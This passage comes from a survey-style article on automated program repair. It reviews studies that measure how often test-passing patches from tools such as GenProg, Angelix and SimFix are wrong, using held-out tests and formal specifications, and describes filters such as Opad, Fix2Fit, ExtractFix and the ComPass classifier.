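| Random | 7 | 14 |
| Most suspicious statements first | 8 | 15 |
| SPR's hand-written rules | 11 | 16 |
| Prophet | 15 | 18 |

The result for random order is close to what the formula predicts. The chances for all 19 bugs, based on the patches Prophet found in the later study, add up to an expected 7.3 correct first patches. The match is partly luck, since the researchers report only one random run and Prophet did not finish searching every space.

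Qi and colleagues quoted a figure of 14 correct repairs for Prophet. That figure comes from an earlier version of the system, which Long and Rinard (2015) trained on 669 fixes and described in *Prophet*. In the same experiment, SPR repaired 11 bugs and random order repaired 5.

One of the bugs Prophet fixed correctly was the fbc bug with the overly strict buffer check, which GenProg's patches had deleted. Several variables could have been used in a new condition that passed the tests, and Prophet tried the right one first, while SPR started with a wrong one.

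Prophet can miss a correct patch that only deletes code, because it ranks such patches low on the grounds that programmers' fixes rarely take that form. The correct patch for the Python defect involving two-digit years was in Prophet's search space, but only GenProg, AE and Kali found it.

### When information beyond the tests matters most

Ranking helps most where the tests are weak. Long and Rinard calculated how many bugs a programmer could fix by reading up to ten passing patches per bug and stopping at the first correct one. For PHP, the programmer would fix 11 bugs with the patches in Prophet's order and an average of 10.4 with the same patches in random order. For the other programs, the figures were 5 and 2.1. The order made little difference for PHP because its tests had already removed most of the wrong patches.

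Repair tools can also use information other than tests and human fixes. ClearView, another tool from Rinard's group, monitors a program during normal use and identifies conditions that always hold. When an attack violates one of them, ClearView generates patches that enforce it. In a trial on ten security holes in Firefox, it stopped nine of the attacks and kept the browser running, using at most three patches for each.

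Those numbers are not directly comparable with Prophet's, because ClearView handles only certain kinds of memory and control-flow errors, and a patch counted as successful if the program survived the attack. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine successful patches to be correct. That proportion is much higher than in the general search spaces, but it also shows that surviving an attack is an easier standard than correctness.

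## Patches checked against held-out tests and formal specifications

The hand audits took experts many hours, and individual verdicts were open to dispute. Researchers have also used two methods that don't require reading the patches. One is to hide some tests from the repair tool and run them on each patch it produces. The other is to write a formal specification of the program and search for an input on which the patched program violates it. Both methods need a description of correct behaviour beyond the tests the tool uses, so the early experiments used very small programs.

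### Repairing student homework

Smith and colleagues used homework from an introductory C course with about 200 students at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting the syllables in a word, and the instructor's own solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked, and after each submission a grading program showed how many tests had passed but not the tests themselves. The researchers collected the faulty submissions in a benchmark called IntroClass, with each student's final version as the human fix.

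Each assignment has two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one, with six to nine tests, from the written requirements. The other has six to ten tests, most of which the researchers generated by running KLEE on the instructor's solution. KLEE analyses a program's code to find inputs that make it take each branch, and the researchers added tests by hand for branches it missed.

A submission counted as faulty if it passed at least one test in a suite and failed at least one. This gave 998 faulty programs, 778 of which failed one of the instructor's tests. In 8,469 of the 8,884 test failures, the program produced the wrong output without crashing, so a crash oracle would have accepted it.

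GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (also published as RSRepair) tried to repair the 778 programs using the instructor's tests. Each tool made 20 attempts per program with the full suite and 20 more with each of three smaller samples, for a total of 62,240 runs. The researchers then ran the hidden KLEE tests on the patches.

| | GenProg | TrpAutoRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a passing patch | 25.9% | 31.1% |
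| Programs patched at least once | 466 (59.9%) | 444 (57.1%) |
| Hidden tests passed by the median patch | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Hidden tests passed, mean | 68.7% | 72.1% |

At least half of each tool's patches therefore failed a quarter or more of the hidden tests, despite passing every test the tool was given. AE did worse, patching 35.7 percent of the programs with a median patch that passed only half of the hidden tests.

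Smith and colleagues recommend that at least some held-out tests run the same code as the test that exposes the bug. They criticise another study for using only tests that never ran the faulty lines, because such tests miss the damage a patch is most likely to do.

### What made the patches better or worse

Once the hidden tests exist, checking another patch takes almost no effort, so the researchers could repeat the repairs under different conditions. This would be impractical if they had to check each patch by hand.

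Patches passed more hidden tests when the tool was given more of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically significant for both tools (p < 0.001), but the researchers caution that none of the trends they found was strong.

TrpAutoRepair did more damage to programs that already passed most of their tests, and often left them worse than before. Such programs have few failures to fix and a lot of working behaviour that a patch can break. GenProg's patches did slightly better on these programs, but the average gain in hidden tests was close to zero.

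The source of the tests had the largest effect. When the researchers swapped the two suites, giving the tools the KLEE tests and hiding the instructor's, the patches did far worse. However, the swap also changed the tests used to judge the patches, so some of the difference could arise because the instructor's tests are harder to pass.

One student's median function shows how the KLEE tests could mislead a tool:

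```c
int med(int n1, int n2, int n3) {
    if (n1==n2 || n1==n3 || (n2<n1 && n1<n3) || (n3<n1 && n1<n2))
        return n1;
    if (n2==n3 || (n1<n2 && n2<n3) || (n3<n2 && n2<n1))
        return n2;
    if (n1<n3 && n3<n2)
        return n3;
}
```

The function works unless the third number is the median and the first is the largest. In that case it reaches the end without returning anything. In one run, GenProg removed the condition `n2<n1 && n1<n3` and inserted this line after the first check:

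```c
if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

Only one of the six KLEE tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number, so the patch passes all six. But it returns 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), when the correct answer for both is 6. The student's original program handled both correctly. It failed only one of the instructor's seven tests, while the patched version fails two.

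In another run with the same tests, GenProg made the function return `n3` whenever no earlier check applied. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues call it reasonable but say the equality checks it keeps from the student's code are incorrect. Those checks are right, because if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. The KLEE tests did not distinguish this patch from the harmful one.

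The researchers also tested two possible remedies for overfitting. One was to remove unnecessary changes from a patch, which GenProg's developers had hoped would reduce overfitting, but doing so made no measurable difference.

The other remedy was to combine patches by voting. For each program with at least three patches from the same tool, the researchers ran all the patched versions on each input and used the most common answer. Voting helped only the patches that TrpAutoRepair generated from the KLEE tests, and the gain was negligible. Voting fails when several patches are wrong in the same way, because they outvote a correct one.

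### Students overfit too

Smith and colleagues also ran the hidden tests on the students' final versions. Many that passed all the instructor's tests failed some of the KLEE tests, so the students had overfitted too. The students' median result was slightly better than either tool's, but the difference was not statistically significant. (In the paper's text, the students' mean is higher than GenProg's, but in a figure caption it is lower.) The students' results varied much more than the tools'.

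The comparison shows that passing a small test suite is weak evidence of correctness, whether a person or a tool wrote the code. It favors the tools less than it may seem to, because the students were beginners and GenProg's developers wanted it to repair software written by professionals. The students also had to fix their programs without seeing the tests, although they had the written requirements, which the tools did not.

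### Tools that solve for a patch

GenProg and TrpAutoRepair copy and delete code more or less at random, and this crude search might explain why their patches overfit. Other tools use the tests to work out what value a faulty expression should have, then construct a new expression with that value. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) checked whether such tools overfit less.

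Their main subject was Angelix, which selects a few suspicious expressions, such as the condition of an `if`, and replaces each with an unknown. It then runs a test while tracking how the output depends on the unknowns, and a logic solver finds values that would give the right output. Finally, Angelix uses the available variables, constants and operators to build expressions that produce those values, changing the originals as little as possible.

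Suppose a test sets `x = 1` and `y = 2` and requires an expression to equal 1. Both `y - x` and `x` pass the test. If the faulty code was `x - y`, Angelix will prefer `y - x` because that patch keeps the subtraction. This is a sensible guess, but the test doesn't show that it's right.

Le and colleagues also ran SemFix, an older tool that changes one expression at a time and doesn't try to stay close to the original. Two other versions of Angelix used different programs, CVC4 and Enumerative, to construct the new expression.

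The tools tried to repair 225 IntroClass programs, with the KLEE tests hidden, and 651 programs from Codeflaws, a collection of faulty programming contest entries. Contestants see about three tests per problem, and the organisers keep about 40 others to judge the entries. The researchers chose Codeflaws bugs that suited these tools, such as a wrong comparison in a condition.

| Tool | IntroClass patches | Failed a hidden test | Codeflaws patches | Failed a hidden test |
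|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 81 | 61 (75%) | 81 | 44 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 71 | 57 (80%) | 91 | 76 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 59 | 48 (81%) | 92 | 80 (87%) |
| SemFix | 99 | 86 (87%) | 56 | 38 (68%) |

More careful reasoning did not prevent overfitting, because the tools still relied on the same few tests. For one faulty median function, Angelix was given the input (6, 2, 8), which required two conditions in the code to be false, and it found an incorrect patch that met this requirement. When the researchers added the input (8, 2, 6), for which the second condition had to be true, Angelix found a correct patch.

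Le and colleagues concluded that the size of the test suite made little difference overall, although that example suggests that more tests should help. They suggested that these tools might therefore be safer than GenProg when tests are poor, but their results give little support for that. With only a quarter of the tests, more than 80 percent of each tool's patches failed a hidden test on both benchmarks, so the failure rate had little room to rise. Angelix's failure rate fell as it got more tests, from 84 to 75 percent on IntroClass and from 88 to 54 percent on Codeflaws.

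Using KLEE's tests did not consistently increase overfitting. When the researchers swapped the suites, Angelix and SemFix overfitted about as often as before, but the rate for the versions with CVC4 and Enumerative rose to about 95 percent. The value of generated tests seems to depend on the tool.

### Hidden tests for real Java bugs

IntroClass programs are so small that a few tests can cover all their code. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues tested whether the results carry over to real software, using 357 bugs from five Java projects in Defects4J. They ran Java versions of GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, along with two tools based on human fixes, Par and SimFix. Par applies 12 templates, such as adding a check for a missing object, and SimFix adapts similar code from the same project using patterns from past fixes. Together, the four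 tools produced patches for 106 of the bugs.

The projects had no second test suite, so the researchers generated one for each patched bug with EvoSuite, a tool that writes Java tests. EvoSuite chose the inputs, and the expected outputs came from the version that the project's programmers had repaired. The researchers kept a bug only if the new tests ran every statement in the methods the programmers had changed and at least 80 percent of the statements in the changed classes. Even after ten half-hour runs of EvoSuite per bug and some tests written by hand, only 71 bugs met this standard. Their test suites had a median of 648 tests.

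| Tool | Bugs patched | Patches that failed a hidden test | Bugs whose best patch improved the program | Bugs whose best patch made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 49 | 75.7% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Par | 38 | 86.2% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| SimFix | 68 | 53.9% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 44 | 80.5% | 32.3% | 41.9% |

The first column covers all 357 bugs, and the others cover only bugs with adequate hidden tests. The last two columns compare the number of hidden tests passed before and after the repair. When a tool found several patches, the researchers counted only the best one, so someone who took the first patch could expect worse results.

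On average, the patched programs passed about 96 percent of the hidden tests, while the faulty programs had passed 98.3 percent before patching. Most of the hidden tests are unrelated to the bug, so even a harmful patch can pass nearly all of them. Motwani and colleagues conclude that patches typically break more than they repair. That is true of the average change, but GenProg and SimFix improved more programs than they harmed when judged by their best patches.

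The study also complicates the earlier finding that more tests produce better patches. Smith and colleagues had used the size of the test suite as a proxy for coverage, while Motwani and colleagues measured how many statements the tests ran and separated this from the number of tests. Larger suites gave better patches and suites with higher coverage gave worse ones, but both effects were extremely small.

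This result makes sense because every suite in the comparison included the tests that exposed the bug, and the researchers varied only the others. Extra coverage elsewhere in a class may do nothing to rule out a bad patch. The origin of the tests mattered more. Tests written by the projects' programmers usually led to better patches than generated tests did, as in IntroClass.

Motwani and colleagues prefer hidden tests to hand inspection because the tests are objective, and they argue that the tests never reject a correct patch. The second claim is too strong for tests generated by EvoSuite, which records whatever the programmers' version does, including details that nobody intended or needs. A correct patch could differ in one of those details and so fail the test. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that their method may favour patches that behave like the human fix. Ahmed, Ganhotra and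 colleagues have since applied hidden tests to repair by language models in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025).

### Checking patches against a formal specification

A held-out test suite checks a patch only on the inputs it contains, while a formal specification covers every possible input. For a function that returns the smallest of four numbers, the specification might be that the result equals one of the inputs and that no input is smaller. A checking tool can then look for any four numbers for which the patched function breaks this rule, without needing a list of correct answers.

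Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, wrote formal specifications for the six IntroClass assignments. They translated each patched program into C# and ran Pex, a tool that explores the paths through a program and uses a solver to find inputs that violate the specification. When Pex found such an input, they ran the untranslated program on it to confirm the failure. They counted a patch as correct if Pex found no violation. Since Pex can miss errors, their counts of correct patches may be too high.

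The researchers tested GenProg, Angelix, Nopol and AutoFix. AutoFix, a tool for the language Eiffel, generates its own tests from a specification. The other three received all the original IntroClass tests, both the instructor's and KLEE's. The researchers then repeated the repairs with roughly 100 or 1,000 extra tests per assignment. For the median function, the smaller set contained every combination of three numbers from −2 to 2. Each cell below gives the number of programs with a passing patch, followed by the number with a correct one.

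| Tool | Faulty programs | Original tests | About 100 more | About 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 570 | 127 / 30 | 256 / 10 | 193 / 11 |
| Angelix | 359 | 89 / 23 | 36 / 33 | 20 / 16 |
| Nopol | 297 | 32 / 6 | 8 / 6 | 8 / 6 |

AutoFix rejected nearly all of its own patches and reported only one, which was wrong. With the original tests, about three-quarters of the programs patched by the other tools were still wrong, even though the tools had used both suites.

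The extra tests helped Angelix and Nopol a great deal. With about 100 more tests, the share of Angelix's patches that were correct rose from 26 to 92 percent, and the number of programs it patched correctly rose from 23 to 33. After the added tests rejected its wrong patches, Angelix went on to find some correct ones, which GenProg had been unable to do on the large C programs. With 1,000 more tests, Angelix ran out of time on 69 programs and repaired fewer. The researchers write that larger test suites reduce overfitting but yield few new repairs, which understates how well Angelix did with about 100 extra tests.

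GenProg's results are hard to believe. Any patch that passes the larger suite also passes the original one, so adding tests should make passing patches rarer, but the number of passing patches doubled. With the smaller set of extra tests, GenProg patched 67 median programs, and every patch was wrong despite giving the right answer for all 125 input combinations. Zemín and colleagues attribute the pattern to GenProg's randomness, but a fault in how the experiment accepted patches seems more likely. *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, the conference version of the study by Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues, reported that GenProg ran out of time on every program when they added either set.

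The 2025 study also checked the hidden-test method. Zemín and colleagues found 2,120 distinct patches for three of the assignments among those Le and colleagues had published. Of these, 422 passed all the original IntroClass tests, but Pex found errors in 342 of them (81 percent).

| Assignment | Passed all the original tests | Also passed Pex |
|---|---|---|
| Median of three numbers | 130 | 66 |
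| Smallest of four numbers | 283 | 11 |
| Digits of a number | 9 | 3 |

This is good evidence that suites of 13 to 16 tests can miss errors even in tiny functions. But the 81 percent figure depends heavily on one assignment, and many of the patches are for the same few programs. It was also unclear which published patches matched the experiments Le and colleagues reported. The percentage shouldn't be applied to other hidden suites, such as the much larger ones for Defects4J.

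Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result in *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*. They argue that neither tests nor manual checks can settle whether a patch is correct, so they used an automated verification tool to check patches for Java programs against formal specifications. All seven repair tools they studied produced overfitting patches, but about 59 percent of the patches were correct.

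Zemín and colleagues argue that researchers should use this kind of check as a standard test of repair tools, since a tool that cannot distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones in a 30-line program is unlikely to do better in a large one. They don't recommend it for everyday software, which rarely has a specification because good ones take a lot of work to write.

That argument is reasonable for wrong patches, but it does not mean the rates apply to other programs. GenProg has very little code to copy in a tiny program, while in a large program it can cause damage that no test detects in many more ways. Translating the programs between languages also removed some bugs and changed others, so the study did not test its four tools on quite the same set of bugs.

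### Why the rates differ

Some of the figures look more alike than they should:

| Study | Tool | Tests the tool used | How the researchers judged patches | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Angelix | Instructor's | KLEE tests | 75% |
| Zemín and colleagues | Angelix | Instructor's and KLEE's | Specification | 74% |
| Motwani and colleagues | GenProg | Programmers' | EvoSuite tests | 76% |
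| Zemín and colleagues | GenProg | Instructor's and KLEE's | Specification | 76% |

The Angelix results nearly match, but the studies differed in two ways with opposite effects. Zemín and colleagues gave the tool more tests, which should have improved its patches, but they also checked the patches more strictly. The two GenProg rows cover different programs, and Motwani and colleagues counted individual patches, while Zemín and colleagues counted patched programs.

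The rate also depends on what counts as failure. Smith and colleagues measured the share of hidden tests that a patch passed, whereas Le and colleagues counted a patch as a failure if it failed even one. If better tests improve a patch so that it fails one hidden test instead of five, the first measure rises and the second doesn't change. This may partly explain why the two groups disagreed about whether larger test suites help.

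Nilizadeh and colleagues probably got a much better result because they used different programs, bugs and tools. Formal checking is, if anything, stricter than hidden tests, so it would not by itself make more patches look correct. The percentage of correct patches depends on the tool, bugs and tests, and the Angelix experiment shows how much it can vary when only the tests change.

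## Automatic filters for passing but wrong patches

Held-out tests and specifications can measure how often a repair tool produces wrong patches, but someone deciding whether to use a patch usually has neither. A filter therefore has to reject wrong patches using whatever other information is available. A test generator can produce thousands of new inputs automatically, but it is hard to know the correct output for each one.

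Test generators such as EvoSuite use the program's current output as the expected result, which is risky when the program is known to be faulty. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a calculator that adds correctly unless the first number is 10, when it subtracts. For the inputs 5 and 5, a generator would produce a test that correctly expects 10. For 10 and 8, it would produce a test that expects 2, and a correct patch would fail that test.

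### Incomplete fixes and regressions

Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways a passing patch can be wrong, and some patches are wrong in both. These match the two conditions in Weimer and colleagues' formula for an ideal repair. A regression breaks something that already worked, as the deletion in `mean` does. An incomplete fix corrects the program's behavior on only some of the inputs it handled wrongly, as a calculator patch does if it corrects only the sum of 10 and 8.

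Generated tests should help catch regressions, because the faulty program already gives the right answer on the inputs that a regression breaks. A recorded test that expects 5 for the list [4, 6] would reject the deletion in `mean`. Incomplete fixes are harder to catch, because the generator records the faulty program's wrong answers on the inputs that would expose such a fix.

Yu and colleagues tested this with UnsatGuided, an addition to Nopol, the Java tool that repairs conditions. UnsatGuided adds EvoSuite's tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each. It keeps the test if Nopol still finds a patch, and drops it if Nopol finds none within twice the time it originally needed, on the assumption that the test probably contradicts the programmers' own tests.

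Nopol patched 42 of 224 Defects4J bugs. To judge the patches, the researchers used the developers' fixed versions to correct the tests' expected outputs. The tests exposed regressions in 19 patches and incomplete fixes in 13; 6 patches had both. UnsatGuided reduced the regressions in 16 of the 19 and removed them entirely in 6, but it made 2 other patches worse. Of the 13 incomplete fixes, 2 improved, 2 got worse and 9 stayed the same.

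Fewer regressions rarely meant a correct patch. The researchers compared one new patch per bug with the human fix, and only one had gone from wrong to correct. That bug was in a mathematics library, where a check fired if a product was zero or more but should have fired only if it was above zero. Nopol's first patch ran the check only if the product was negative, so the check could never fire, which was equivalent to deleting it. With the extra tests, Nopol usually made the check run only if the product was not zero, which is correct.

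*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), an earlier version of the study, also tried generated tests with generate-and-validate tools and reported that the tests had little effect on discarding overfitting patches.

The generated tests also missed 14 of the 40 wrong patches even with corrected outputs. So besides lacking the right answers, the generator sometimes never tries an input that would reveal the error.

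### The developer patch as a reference

The right answers can also come from the developers' fixed version, as in the study by Motwani and colleagues. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus used this method in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) to assess 638 patches that 14 tools had produced for Defects4J bugs. They generated about 4.5 million tests with EvoSuite and Randoop, which builds tests from random sequences of function calls.

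The tests caught 274 (72 percent) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged wrong, and wrongly flagged 6 of the 257 patches judged correct. Some false alarms arose because the generator used inputs the function was never meant to accept, and three came from optimisations or imperfections in the human fix.

This method can detect both regressions and incomplete fixes, but it requires already having the fix that a repair tool is supposed to find. It is therefore useful to researchers who evaluate repair tools, but not to a programmer with an unfixed bug.

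The study also shows that the labels "correct" and "wrong" can be unreliable. Ye and colleagues found that 10 patches earlier researchers had judged correct were wrong. In another case, three tools had produced the same patch for a bug in a charting library. The first tool's developers had called it correct, the second's had called it wrong, and the third's could not tell. After an email discussion, the second and third groups agreed that it was correct. Researchers score filters against labels like these, so small differences between filters' scores mean little.

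### Comparing runs before and after the patch

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, use a rule of thumb that needs no reference fix. A correct patch should barely change how the program runs on a passing test, but should noticeably change how it runs on a failing one. They record the sequence of statements that each run executes and compare two runs by this formula:

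distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer run)

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of statements that appears in both runs in the same order, possibly with gaps. Identical runs have a distance of 0, and runs with no statement in common have a distance of 1.

The filter first generates up to 20 new tests that run the patched function. The right outputs for these tests are unknown, so it labels each one as passing or failing to match the original test that ran most similarly on the faulty program. It then runs all the tests with and without the patch and measures how much each run changes. It rejects the patch if any passing test's run changes by 0.25 or more, or if the largest change among the passing tests is at least as big as the average change among the failing ones.

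For `mean`, with [7] as the passing test and the empty list as the failing one, the distances are:

| Patch | List [7] | Empty list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check inserted before line 8 | 0.11 | 0.40 | accepted |
| Line 8 deleted | 0.13 | 0.25 | accepted |
| `return 0;` inserted at the top | 1.00 | 1.00 | rejected |

The filter easily rejects the patch that skips the whole function. It accepts the deletion of line 8 because removing one statement from the run changes it about as much as adding one. Adding [4, 6] as a test would not help, because the distance measures which statements run, not what the function returns.

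A real case of the first kind is a bug that threw an exception when a program drew a chart with no data. jKali's patch made the drawing function return immediately. The patch passed because both the failing test and a related passing test checked only that no exception occurred. But the passing test had previously drawn a chart and now drew nothing, and the filter can detect this large change without analyzing the image.

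Xiong and colleagues tried the filter on 139 patches from Java repair tools. It rejected 62 of the 110 wrong patches (56 percent), including 9 of the 17 from jKali, and none of the 29 correct ones. Most of the benefit came from the original tests, since the filter still rejected 54 wrong patches without generated tests.

The filter accepted all 29 patches labeled correct, including five from Nopol's results in the earlier Java audit by Martinez and colleagues. Yu and colleagues ran generated tests for three of those five bugs, and some failed. After checking the audit's patches for the three bugs by hand, they concluded that all three were wrong. If so, the filter accepted three more wrong patches. It also rejected 16 of 194 developer patches, or 8 percent, because a good fix sometimes greatly changes the path through the program. Correct patches from the tools of the time were mostly small,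 which made them easy to accept.

### Forbidden kinds of edit

A filter can also reject patches by their form, without running anything. In 2016, Tan and colleagues proposed a list of "anti-patterns", which are kinds of edit that typically produce wrong patches, such as only deleting code. When Xiong and colleagues applied seven of these rules by hand to their 139 patches, the rules rejected 27 wrong patches and one correct one. Fourteen of the 27 had passed the execution filter, so the two filters together would have caught 76 of the 110 wrong patches. But deletion is sometimes right, and a strict ban on it would have rejected all five of GenProg's correct patches in the C audit.

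### Opad and the absence of new crashes

A crash oracle doesn't need to know the correct output, so a filter can apply it to any input. GenProg's developers had already used random requests this way to check three finished patches. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a filter called Opad.

Opad generates inputs with AFL, a fuzzer that repeatedly alters existing inputs and keeps the ones that reach new paths in the code. It starts from the programmers' non-crashing tests and stops after two hours without a new path. Opad then runs both the faulty and the patched program on each input, checking for crashes and using Valgrind to detect memory errors and leaks. It also runs the programmers' own tests under Valgrind.

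Opad rejects a patch if the patched program does worse than the faulty one on any input. It compares the two because real programs contain other bugs, which even a correct patch leaves in place. Yang and colleagues found that if Opad also counted failures the faulty program already had, it would have rejected correct patches for 53 percent of the bugs. However, because Opad ignores inputs that crash the program both before and after the patch, it is poorly suited to detecting incomplete fixes.

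The researchers tried Opad on patches for 45 bugs from GenProg's benchmark:

| Tool | Wrong patches | Rejected by Opad |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg and AE | 120 | 49 (41%) |
| Kali | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| SPR | 290 | 265 (91%) |
| Total | 427 | 321 (75%) |

The 75 percent gives too favourable a picture, because 248 of the 321 rejections were for one libtiff bug, and Opad rejected every patch for that bug, including the correct one. For the other bugs, it rejected 73 of 179 wrong patches, or 41 percent. The faulty libtiff program had always stopped before it reached an obsolete assertion. The correct patch let it continue, and the assertion failed. Some or all of the 248 wrong patches may have failed for the same reason.

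In all, Opad rejected three correct patches and kept the correct ones for ten bugs. The other two correct patches it rejected were for PHP, where they triggered extra memory reports.

The filter did help SPR find one correct patch it had missed, for another libtiff bug. This bug made the program run a recovery routine on some well-formed images. SPR's wrong patches added `&& 0` to the condition for running the routine, so it never ran. On damaged images, the program used a garbage value as an array index and crashed. Opad rejected 13 such patches, and SPR went on to find the correct one, which changed a 1 in the condition to a 2.

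Yang and colleagues report that Opad raised the number of bugs SPR repaired correctly from 11 to 12, but that result uses only the crash check. When the memory checks are also on, the two PHP repairs are lost and the total falls to 10, one fewer than without Opad.

Opad failed to reject ten of Kali's 17 wrong patches, because removing code often removes behaviour without causing a crash. One of the ten was for the libtiff bug with the faulty overflow check, although Opad rejected five of the six GenProg and AE patches for that bug.

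Better oracles would have helped with only some of the bugs. In only 9 of the 45 cases did at least one generated input make the faulty program and the correctly patched one behave differently in a way related to the bug. For the other 36, even a perfect oracle could not have shown from the generated inputs whether a patch had fixed the bug, though it might have revealed regressions.

Crash checks are even weaker in Java, which prevents many memory errors by design. Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad to look for new exceptions instead. The adapted version rejected none of their 110 wrong patches with 20 tests per patch, and it rejected 3 with up to 50 tests per patch.

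### How Fix2Fit looks for crashing patches

Opad generates its inputs without regard to how the candidate patches differ. Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair*, built Fix2Fit to search for inputs that separate one patch from another. It works on crashes, with the crash reproducer as the negative test and a few of the project's own tests as positive ones:

1. Fix2Fit lists all the passing patches it can make by changing an assignment, changing a condition or putting a new `if` around a statement.
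2. It groups together patches whose new expressions take the same values on every test so far.
3. It mutates the crash reproducer to create new inputs, favouring those that come close to the patched code.
4. When an input splits a group, Fix2Fit keeps it and tries more variations of it, since similar inputs may split other groups.
5. It rejects any patch with which the program crashes or sets off a sanitizer, unless the faulty program already had an unrelated crash on that input.

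Unlike Opad, Fix2Fit rejects a patch in its last step if the original crash still occurs on a new input. No one has to supply the correct output to tell that the crash remains, so Fix2Fit can detect some incomplete fixes. Generated tests barely helped with these in Yu and colleagues' study.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with a bug in FFmpeg, a collection of video software. Before writing some decoded data, the program should check that at least `width+4` bytes remain in a buffer, and otherwise return an error. The faulty check required only `width+3`, so the program overflowed the buffer when exactly that many bytes remained. Fix2Fit found 1,807 passing patches. The table shows what four of them do for different amounts of remaining space:

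| Return an error if space is | width | width+2 | width+3 (reproducer) | width+4 (valid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `> width+1` | overflow | error | error | error |
| `> width+2` | overflow | overflow | error | error |
| `< width+4` (correct) | error | error | error | decodes |
| `< width+5` | error | error | error | error |

Inputs that leave less space eliminate the first two patches. The last one survives, although it refuses valid data when exactly `width+4` bytes remain. Crash checks can't catch this mistake because the program returns an error instead of crashing. A condition that is always true would also prevent this overflow, but it would refuse all data that reached it.

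The researchers ran Fix2Fit for 24 hours on each of 81 bugs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. They then tested the surviving patches with inputs from two other fuzzers, AFL and AFLGo:

| Project | Passing patches rejected | Survivors with no crash found | Groups left per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj.4 (map projections) | 71% | 99% | 4.8 |
| Libarchive (archives) | 28% | 97% | 74.4 |
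| FFmpeg (video) | 61% | 95% | 98.9 |
| Openjpeg (images) | 56% | 91% | 47.3 |
| Libssh (secure connections) | 51% | 99% | 28.3 |
| Libchewing (text input) | 95% | 99% | 1.3 |

Fix2Fit filtered out crashing patches better than ordinary fuzzing did. On average, 96.3 percent of its surviving patches caused no crash on any fuzzer's inputs, compared with 85.4 percent when AFL generated the tests. For FFmpeg, Fix2Fit rejected 61 percent of the passing patches, while AFL rejected 52 percent.

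These figures measure freedom from crashes, not correctness. Gao and colleagues did not sort the patches into correct and wrong ones, so their results don't show what share of the wrong patches Fix2Fit removed or whether it also removed any correct ones. A patch that it rejected for crashing was usually wrong, but Opad's results on libtiff show that a correct patch can expose an older bug. The last column is a better guide to what survived. Any two groups left for a bug behave differently on at least one input, and for FFmpeg about 99 groups were left.

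Gao and colleagues estimate that knowing the right output for five to ten of the new inputs would raise the share of patches removed to 93 percent. They assume that each known output rules out all but one of the groups of patches it separates, which seems optimistic because different expressions can produce the same output. Still, asking a programmer for a few well-chosen outputs is much more practical than asking for thousands.

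### Deriving a condition from the crash

Fuzzing can miss the one input that would make a bad patch crash. *Beyond Tests* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes ExtractFix, which works out a condition that must hold on every input instead of sampling inputs. It derives this condition from a single crash, using a template for that type of error. For a division, the condition is that the divisor is not zero, so for `mean` it would be `n != 0` at line 8. ExtractFix then works backwards through the code to find what must be true at the patch location for that condition to hold, and constructs a patch that guarantees it.

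The ExtractFix paper gives the example of a function in Coreutils, a set of basic Unix commands, that fills a buffer by repeatedly copying its beginning, doubling the length each time. For a 13-byte buffer, the loop stopped one step too early and the last copy overlapped its own source, which C does not allow for the copying function the program used. Fix2Fit produced a patch that ran the extra step when the position was 6, which fixed the bug for 13 bytes but not for 7. ExtractFix derived the condition that the size must be at most twice the position, and changed `i < size/2` to `i <= size/2`, which is equivalent to the developers' fix.

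This deals with incomplete fixes more directly than fuzzing does, because the condition covers every input that could cause the same crash at that point. But it doesn't determine what the program should do instead of crashing. A version of `mean` that returns 99 for an empty list, or that does no division at all, never divides by zero. Gao and colleagues favour patches that change the program as little as possible, which makes such patches less likely but doesn't rule them out.

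### Classifiers trained on labelled patches

Researchers have also trained models to predict from the code alone whether a patch is correct. In a recent example, *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) built on BERT, a language model that turns text into numerical representations. They first trained it on about 485,000 pieces of code and rewritten versions that do the same thing, such as a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop, so that code with the same meaning would get similar representations. They then trained it further on patches labelled correct or wrong.

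ComPass correctly classified 88.35 percent of 2,274 patches that more than 30 tools produced for Defects4J bugs. That is 6.33 percentage points better than APPT, an earlier classifier also based on BERT. Zhang and colleagues suggest using ComPass to sort patches before human review or checks that take more computation.

That accuracy is high, but its practical value depends on what share of the passing patches are correct. Suppose a classifier is right 88 percent of the time on correct and wrong patches alike, and a tool produces 1,000 passing patches, of which 100 are correct. The classifier would accept 88 of the correct patches and 108 of the 900 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted patches would still be wrong. A classifier's rejection is also harder to check than one from Opad or Fix2Fit, because those tools supply an input that a programmer can run to see the patched program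 fail.

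## How programmers judged and used generated patches

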